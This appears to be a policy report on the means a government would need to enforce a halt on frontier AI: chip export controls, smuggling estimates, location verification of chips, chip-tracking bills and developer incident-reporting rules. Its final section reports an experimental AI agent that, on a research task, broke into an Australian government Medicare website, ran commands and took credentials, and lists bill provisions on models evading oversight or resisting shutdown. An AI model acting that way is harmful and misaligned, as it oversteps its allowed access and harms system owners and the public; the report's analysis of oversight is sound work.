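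The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Suppliers elsewhere must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including whether a restricted company owns or controls them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These records and reports would give officials a much better idea of whom to contact during a halt.

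The threshold is better suited to competition with China than to a strict halt. At full speed, 750 H100s would take over four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a Chinese company that stayed under the threshold at one data centre would have trouble training a frontier model there. But the same chips would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in about 15 days. A halt on those terms would need a threshold many times lower and a way to stop customers from combining small rentals from unconnected data centres.

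Companies reacted quickly. Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million chip lease, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. This is encouraging for a government planning a halt, because it suggests that export law can influence within days how chips are used in other countries.

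BIS's restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive a court case, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over rented computing, apparently because it thought existing law did not. BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals, which companies are likely to dispute. The House has passed the bill, and if it became law, officials would have a firmer basis for acting quickly in an emergency.

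### How many chips get past the controls?

The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI, is that smugglers took about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. That median estimate would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Epoch AI reached it by estimating the smuggled total in two ways.

In one method, Epoch AI starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists have described as diverted or missing, which total about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It lowers this number to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It guesses that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of diverted computing power, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This gives an estimate of about 530,000 H100 equivalents.

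The other method starts with China's grey market, where sellers operate fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid the trade. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). After allowing for buyers who bypass the market, it estimates about 700,000 H100 equivalents.

The two results are close, but that is weaker confirmation than it appears, partly because some of the same chips may be in both sets of evidence. Almost 90% of the alleged diversion comes from two cases, Megaspeed and an indictment of employees at the server maker Supermicro, and neither has been proved in court. The detection rate is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI also averages the two distributions, which produces a narrower range than either method gives alone.

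Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are not independent, since Epoch AI also used part of the CNAS model.

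C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) concludes that restricted chips still reach Chinese universities and research institutions.

The width of the range is a bigger problem for a halt than the median. Even at the low estimate, the US government does not know the location of smuggled chips equivalent to 290,000 H100s. The Chinese government may know more, or could find out, since it has authority over the owners. Smuggled chips would therefore be a serious obstacle to a halt that the United States tried to impose on China, but a smaller one if both governments wanted the halt to work.

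### Do controls push China to build its own supply chain?

Critics argue that controls backfire by giving Chinese companies a reason to stop depending on American technology. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) observes that export controls have rarely stopped technology from spreading in the long run. A Chinese supply chain would make a halt harder to enforce, because its factories would create no American sales records and American officials could not cut off their supplies.

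Some evidence supports the critics. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, and the market researcher TrendForce projected that domestic suppliers would capture about half of China's high-end market that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. American officials cited the critics' concern when they allowed H200 sales, hoping that access to a good foreign chip would weaken demand for Chinese ones.

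China's capacity to make AI chips is still small compared with Nvidia's output. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumes very high production at Huawei: 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power Huawei produces would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is improving its chips and expanding faster. Epoch AI similarly expects Huawei to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and to remain three to four years behind on individual chips until at least 2030. Estimates of the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950 differ considerably. Epoch AI rates it at about half an H100, while Tom's Hardware places a version of it between the H100 and H200.

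Equipment controls explain much of this gap. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they have kept SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, at an older generation of manufacturing. SMIC can still expand at that level, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 by 2027. That would be enough for millions of Ascend chips a year, as reported in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. HBM, which BIS has controlled since December 2024, is now the tighter limit. Chinese memory makers are improving, but Epoch AI does not expect them to close the gap by 2030.

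Selling China more chips probably would not make it stop developing its own. China restricted H20 imports after the United States had lifted its ban on selling them, and when the United States approved H200 sales, Chinese regulators considered requiring companies that imported the chip to buy domestic ones too. A government that sees dependence on American chips as a danger has reason to reduce it with or without export controls. The controls may speed this up, but nobody has shown by how much.

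Comparisons with Nvidia are informative about a race, in which the side with more computing power has an advantage, but they can mislead about a halt, where the concern is whether a country has enough chips to do something forbidden. If Epoch AI is right about the Ascend 950, a cluster of 100,000 would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, and perhaps two or three times as long in practice. Huawei does not need to rival Nvidia to make that many chips. According to *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, it planned to make about 600,000 of an earlier model, the 910C, in 2026.

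Export controls on chips can limit how far China gets ahead during an American halt, but they cannot replace Chinese participation in the halt. They also encourage Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips, as DeepSeek did with the H800. Efficient methods spread through publications and open models, which weakens compute thresholds everywhere. Developers outside China also have commercial reasons to use less compute, so the controls are probably only part of the cause.

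On the evidence so far, equipment and memory controls help a future halt more than chip controls do. They slow the growth of a supply chain that outsiders cannot monitor, and the delay seems likely to last for the rest of the decade. The effect of chip controls is less certain, because they limit China's current stock of chips but also give its chipmakers a protected market.

### Would Beijing trust a government that has restricted its chips?

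A joint halt would require China to accept limits on its AI industry from a country that has openly tried to hold that industry back. Chinese officials could easily see an American proposal for a halt as another attempt to do so, particularly if it came while the United States was ahead.

China has already shown signs of distrusting American chips. In 2025 it raised concerns about security risks in Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia publicly denied that its chips contained "backdoors" for remote access or control. Several proposals for a halt depend on devices inside chips that report the chips' location or limit what they can do. China will be reluctant to accept such devices from an American supplier, and each new American restriction gives it more reason to refuse them.

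Supporters of controls can reply that rivals negotiate because they have something to gain, and China might want access to chips. Talks have also continued, with Trump meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect. That shows only that the two governments can meet while they disagree about chips. Agreeing to inspections would be a much bigger step.

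The argument that export controls give the United States leverage to negotiate a halt is stronger in principle than in practice. When it relaxed its policy on the H200 chip, it publicly sought a 25% charge in return, rather than any commitment from China on AI development or inspections. To use controls as leverage for a halt, the United States would have to decide in advance what it would give up and what it wants in exchange. Scher and colleagues also advise governments to avoid actions that would make an agreement harder, and it is unclear how to reconcile this with keeping the supply chain in a few countries. A control with a stated condition for its removal would fit that advice better than one whose declared purpose is to weaken China's chip industry.

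### The bills before Congress

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it, though it has passed a defence bill every year for the past half century. Lau and colleagues list a fourth bill, the BLADE Act, among the proposals lawmakers circulated in November, but Eastland does not name it among those leaders approved.

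The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. The bill would also cover other countries of concern and restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies. Lau and colleagues describe a version with a permanent ban. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. US officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies such as ASML. Negotiators softened one provision so that these companies could still service restricted machines in China with US permission. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, concerns where chips are after export.

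C4ADS lists the lack of a permanent legal basis among the weaknesses of the present controls, and these bills would partly correct it. A later administration could no longer approve Blackwell sales as easily as the present one approved the H200. The MATCH Act is probably the most useful of the three for a halt years away, since equipment takes longer to replace than a shipment of chips. But a law that keeps a careless president from giving away American leverage would also restrict a president who wants to trade it for inspections. An 18-month ban would leave more room for that trade than a permanent one.

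## Can governments find out where the AI chips are and who uses them?

From export licences, officials can learn who first bought a chip abroad, but little about what happened to it afterwards and almost nothing about chips sold inside the United States. Compute visibility means knowing how many AI chips exist, where they are, who controls them and what they are doing. Outsiders have made some progress in estimating how many there are. Epoch AI's figures for China's share imply that the world had computing power equal to around 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. But that total doesn't show where the chips are, which officials who order a halt need to know.

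Chipmakers know who first buys their advanced chips, large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors can visit them. Dorsey (2026) therefore exaggerates in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* when writing of these chips that "we have no idea where they go". But each source of information has large gaps, and nobody yet has the job of combining them.

### Sales records and registers

Few companies design advanced AI chips, so their sales records are the best place to start an inventory. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* recommends asking suppliers about both past and future shipments. It also cites forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If the first forecast is right, chips that existed in mid-2025 will supply only about a tenth of the total by mid-2027. A government that recorded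 only new sales would therefore cover most computing power fairly soon, but at that growth rate, each year of delay in starting would triple the amount left unrecorded.

A sales record goes out of date when the buyer resells the chip or moves it. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose a global registry that records each time a chip changes hands. Data-centre operators would also have to declare their sites and the chips in them. Officials could then subtract the declared and scrapped chips from the number sold, and investigate the difference. A subtraction like this left about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips unaccounted for, but it doesn't show where they went. They may have been at a site that Nvidia had not catalogued.

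### Power and satellite data

Governments can use electricity consumption to check for large clusters of AI chips without relying on the owners' honesty. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and its substations and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Grid operators must plan for a load of that size well in advance, so a government can learn about the site before it opens.

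Smaller sites are much harder to notice. BIS's remote-access rule allows up to 750 H100s without a licence, and these would draw about 1 megawatt, which is ordinary for an industrial building. MIRI's draft treaty would permit 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and these would draw about 22 kilowatts, about as much as three home electric-car chargers. Even at a large site, power and satellite data cannot identify the customers, and other kinds of data centre can look much the same from outside.

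### Identity checks on cloud customers

Data centre owners often rent their chips to other companies, so officials also need to know who the tenants are. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require cloud companies to follow "know your customer" rules, as banks already do. A cloud company would confirm each customer's identity and ultimate owner, and record how much computing power the customer rents.

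Some operators already have commercial reasons to do this. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia began requiring foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that, after BIS announced its remote-access rule in November, chip sellers told "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to drop Chinese customers altogether.

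An operator must know its customers to meet such conditions. But Nvidia's sales staff passed on the 51% condition verbally, and officials get no customer lists from it. The condition also concerns nationality, while a halt would depend on how much compute each developer uses. A developer that rents from several providers may look small to each of them, so someone would have to combine the providers' records. Customer checks also miss any developer that owns its data centres.

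### Inspections

Inspectors can test whether an operator's records are true without counting every chip. Suppose an operator lists 100,000 chips but 5% of them are missing. An inspector who asks to see 60 of the listed chips, chosen at random, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. If only 1% are missing, the inspector must check about 300 chips to have the same chance. This method only tests chips on the list, so inspectors still need other sources to find undeclared buildings.

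Operators must not know in advance when inspectors will come or which chips they will check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which would give a dishonest operator time to move chips. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason.

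Leaving inspections to the seller has not worked well. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had examined all of Megaspeed's facilities and counted every unit, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube del sudeste* (2026). Nvidia promised in December 2025 to visit the facilities again, but in November 2026 it declined to say whether it had. BIS would need many more staff to do the inspections itself. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as so limited that stopping smuggling has been almost impossible.

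### How signal delay shows where a chip is

Location verification would let officials check where chips are without visiting them. In the version closest to wide use, a trusted server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key it has held since manufacture and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the server measures how long the reply took.

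The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. If the server were in Singapore, the chip could not be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, but allowing for them only raises the limit to 1,500 km, which still rules out mainland China.

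A short delay proves that a chip is near, but cable detours and network congestion can cause a long delay at any distance, so even a chip in the next building might take 10 milliseconds to reply. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be where the circles around them all overlap. Near a border, the landmark has to be close to the chip. For a data centre 100 km from China, officials would want a server very close to it and a reply within a millisecond.

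The test works only if the key stays secret, since anyone who extracted it could answer in the chip's place. A valid reply also doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. A missing reply is even harder to interpret, because the chip may have broken, its owner may keep it offline for security, or smugglers may have taken it. If 1% of a million chips failed to answer, officials would have 10,000 cases to explain.

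An export-control officer may only need to know that a chip is not in China, but an inspector enforcing a halt needs to know which building it is in. A location estimate that covers a circle 1,000 km across is too imprecise for that. Officials would also need a register of declared addresses, and could then use the signal delay to test whether an address was plausible.

### Which chips could answer, and at what cost?

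Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, already collects network delay along with readings such as temperature and power use. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on The Register, says that every Nvidia data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip it sells for AI) carries a digital certificate that the system uses to sign this data. But according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software uses cryptography to confirm a chip's identity only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, though it also works with the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200.

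Dorsey notes that engineers have demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s, so Hopper chips can probably support a proper check too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gave location tracking built into chips a low readiness grade, which now looks out of date for simple location checks. Protecting the key against a government that owns the chip and has its own laboratories is much harder. The software does not support Nvidia's older A100, and other chipmakers would need their own systems.

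The Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that signal-based checks would be the cheapest of the main options, as reported in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This is plausible, since most of the work is software that an operator installs once, while inspectors have to travel. Making the checks secure may cost more, because people could profit from defeating them. According to TechRadar, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips that cost about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, so someone who defeated the check on one rack could gain about $2.2 million.

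### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would legally require some of these methods. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland reports that in early December it was one of the three chip bills awaiting a vote as part of the annual defence bill, and that negotiators had not changed them much.

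The most detailed recent text is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department 210 days to recommend ways of detecting smuggled chips, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to make them final. After that, advanced data-centre chips going to or moving within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism". Commerce could accept any of several kinds:

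- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a trusted company, such as an American cloud provider, that it still controls all its chips
- location checks through a trusted server
- another method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

Some of these options would help a halt much more than others. A company's statement about its own chips is of limited use if that company is resisting the halt. All the options also help show that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, which requires much less information than an inventory.

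The more useful provision for a halt would let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. But Commerce would not have to keep this record. Rehman argues that it should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. For anyone who wants the option of a halt, making the record compulsory is probably the best change Congress could make to the bill.

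Even a compulsory record would leave out the chips that matter most for an American halt, because the June text does not apply to chips in the United States. It also excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres. With 30 days' notice to Congress, Commerce could waive the requirements on several grounds, including a finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness.

The timetable is also slow. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic duty could start as late as December 2027. The original bill allowed 180 days. Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after passage.

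The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account to reporters, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, complains that trade associations want proof on a global scale before any law takes effect, which nobody can provide without deploying the technology. The group is right about that, but prototypes do not show how many false alarms millions of chips would produce.

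### Nvidia's requirement for overseas cloud providers

Nvidia introduced its own checks on overseas chips before Congress acted. In early November 2026, it told cloud companies in South-East Asia that they must enrol their chips in Fleet Intelligence to be official Nvidia partners. The software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds elsewhere outside the United States.

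This could fill some gaps sooner than the Chip Security Act. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. If those GPUs are as powerful on average as the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites, 100,000 of them have the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, which was around 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and is a smaller share now.

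Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software also measures how hard each chip is working and how much data passes between chips. Inspectors would want much the same information to tell training from inference. But when Nvidia announced the South-East Asian requirement, operators did not have to share location data with the US government by default, and a spokesperson had said that regulators who wanted data would contact the users directly. BIS would therefore get the data during an audit rather than continuously.

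Nvidia has not announced a deadline, a penalty for refusing or the exact method for checking location. It could also drop the requirement when political pressure eases. To rely on this system during a halt, a government would need a law that kept it running and gave officials access to the data.

### Are location checks a back door?

The main security objection is that a system for checking chips remotely could also let outsiders spy on or interfere with them. China made a similar complaint about Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, which Nvidia rejected. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a statement in which China's cyber regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely.

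Tracking chips and shutting them down are separate functions, though people often debate them together. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes American policy as seeking both. Nvidia designed its Fleet Intelligence software only to read data, and it cannot disable a chip. Customers install the software themselves and can examine its source code to see what it collects. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that chips already transmit data about temperature and power, and that adding location requires little technical change.

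These replies address the worry about the monitoring software fairly well, but they can't settle suspicions about the chip itself. A customer who has read the software's code still doesn't know everything the hardware can do. A Chinese official who distrusts Nvidia would have the same reason to distrust an H20 without monitoring software.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says a draft of the Chip Security Act would prohibit features that could disable a chip without due process. The June text is weaker. It would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, hardware changes or anything that seriously undermines cybersecurity, but it is debatable whether Commerce could require them on its own initiative.

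Location checks alone cannot enforce a halt. Researchers have proposed stronger hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that report on or restrict the chip's use. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose licences that chips check offline, in addition to the computation limits in their Compute Pause Button. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its operating licence before going online, according to Infobae. Depending on the design, officials might carry out a halt by refusing to renew licences.

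The back-door objection is much stronger against this kind of licensing. Whoever controlled the licences, or stole the means of issuing them, could stop chips in other countries' hospitals, banks and armed forces. Foreign governments might accept location checks in exchange for easier access to American chips, which the original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) offered as a benefit. But they have far more reason to refuse a chip that Washington can turn off. If the United States added that power to a tracking system, it could lose the visibility that tracking alone would have provided.

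### How complete would the inventory have to be?

An inventory that covered 99% of the world's computing power would still miss about 220,000 H100 equivalents. They could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over five days if they ran at full speed in one cluster. But that cluster would draw about 300 megawatts, so power and satellite data would probably reveal it. Scattering the chips across hundreds of small sites would make them much harder to find, but also much harder to use for one large training run, because the chips would need to exchange data constantly.

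For a short halt aimed at frontier developers, finding every large cluster matters more than finding every chip. If the halt also forbade smaller clusters, governments would have to track chips much more thoroughly.

| Halt | Cluster that officials must find | Power needed | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short order aimed at the largest training runs | About 100,000 H100s | 140 megawatts | A register of large data centres, checked against power and satellite data |
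| A halt that used BIS's remote-access threshold | More than about 750 H100s | 1 megawatt | Sales records, customer checks and inspections as well |
| MIRI's draft treaty | More than 16 H100s | 22 kilowatts | A record of nearly every AI chip, including resales |

A government that starts now could achieve what the first row describes, at least for sites on its own territory. No system in operation comes close to achieving what the last row describes. Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China alone ranges from about 1% to 7% of the implied world total.

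Older chips matter mainly for the strictest halt. An A100 has about a third of an H100's computing power, so around 50 A100s match the limit of 16 H100s. Officials would have to trace older chips through old sales records and inspections, but these chips' share of total computing power shrinks as companies install newer ones.

Consumer chips raise a similar problem. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has roughly a sixth of an H100's speed for this kind of work, so about 100 cards could in theory match the treaty's limit, though the slower connections between them would make training a large model inefficient. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers unless advanced models have already spread widely or dangerous work needs very little compute. In either case, a government would have to record what private individuals buy and keep at home. That would not be a light-touch measure,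 and it comes close to the surveillance that Hodak warned about.

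## Would developers' reports give a government enough warning?

Officials could use an inventory of chips to learn where to enforce a halt, but not whether they had a reason to order one. For that they depend mostly on developers, who are usually the first to find out what their models can do and have done. Several laws and bills require developers to report plans to train a model, the results of safety tests, or incidents in which a model caused harm or escaped control. A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is a test case for whether such reports would arrive in time.

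### What developers have to report

The broadest American reporting duty lasted fifteen months. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the Commerce Department if they were training or planning to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Anyone who owned a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and computing power. Officials would need to find clusters of about that size to enforce a short halt.

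In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have turned these duties into quarterly reports on training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including any that companies planned for the next six months. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report, and that the work would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of work for one employee. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule.

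The six-month forecast was probably the most valuable part of the BIS rule for a government that wants the option of a halt, because officials could have learned of a training run before it began. Neither California's law nor any federal rule now requires developers to give this notice. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that a model will reach that level.

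The AI Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

California was the first American state to act. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Illinois passed its own frontier safety law, SB 315, in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups it with the other two as closely related.

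The Trump administration chose a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order does not require developers to report incidents, and it says the scheme may not be read as a basis for compulsory licensing. Earlier drafts had a 90-day window. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the technology industry.

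The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The bill recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration
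- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means at least $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured
- loss of control of a model
- a model's deception of its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of these four require no harm, and that the sponsors' first draft in June allowed 15 days. Another House bill, Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would allow seven days and cover models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

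| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers and owners of large clusters | Training plans, security of weights, test results, location and size of clusters | Commerce Department | On an ongoing basis | 10²⁶ operations for a model; 10²⁰ a second for a cluster |
| BIS proposed rule (never final) | The same | Current training runs and clusters, and plans for the next six months | BIS | Every quarter | The same |
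| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Models that reach the threshold; serious incidents | European Commission | Two weeks for models; 2 to 15 days for incidents | 10²⁵ operations |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents; for large developers, also risks from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger; every quarter for internal use | 10²⁶ operations; large means over $500 million in yearly revenue |
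| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | State Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Access to the model | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Hacking ability, at a level the NSA director sets |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers of models that Commerce designates | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches, safety incidents | Commerce Department | Seven days | Capability levels that Commerce sets |
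| FRONTIER Act as introduced (bill) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents; for large developers, also risks from internal use | Commerce Department | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if life is in danger; every quarter for internal use | 10²⁶ operations; large means over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |

Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later.

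### The Medicare breach

At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026 in Canberra (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI trains its models to find and interpret public information by giving them research questions, one of which was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria.

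Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare site, run by Services Australia, and found that it could make the server run commands sent through the public page, without a password. According to OpenAI's statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands, wrote files to the server, and retrieved internal files, login credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened any patient's records.

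The model was experimental. OpenAI did not intend to release it, and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, the company began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the breach. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email sent at 2.42 am to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff read it the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

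The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also said that investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

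### When would each law have required a report?

OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the breach. It apparently did not know about it for the first 54 days, then knew for 29 days before telling the agency. Reporting deadlines generally start when a developer discovers an incident, so they could have shortened only the 29 days. The table assumes that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest date that fits the documents, and that each law was in force and covered the incident.

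| Rule | Deadline | Days after the breach | Why the duty might not have applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 15 August | 57 | Still a bill; depends on the meaning of "loss of control" |
| RAISE Act | 15 August | 57 | Not in force until 2027 |
| EU code of practice | 17 August | 59 | The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 19 August | 61 | Still a bill; Commerce would first have to designate the model |
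| SB 53 | 27 August | 69 | Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | 83 | |

The two executive orders and the BIS rule do not appear because none of them required incident reports. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would set the same 15-day reporting deadline as SB 53, but it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

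The fastest deadline would have saved a useful 26 days out of 83, but Commerce would still have heard about the Medicare breach eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks after the breach, too soon for any deadline that starts at discovery to have warned officials. If they had known in June that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government server during an ordinary research task, they could have asked the company to tighten its controls before it ran a test of hacking skills.

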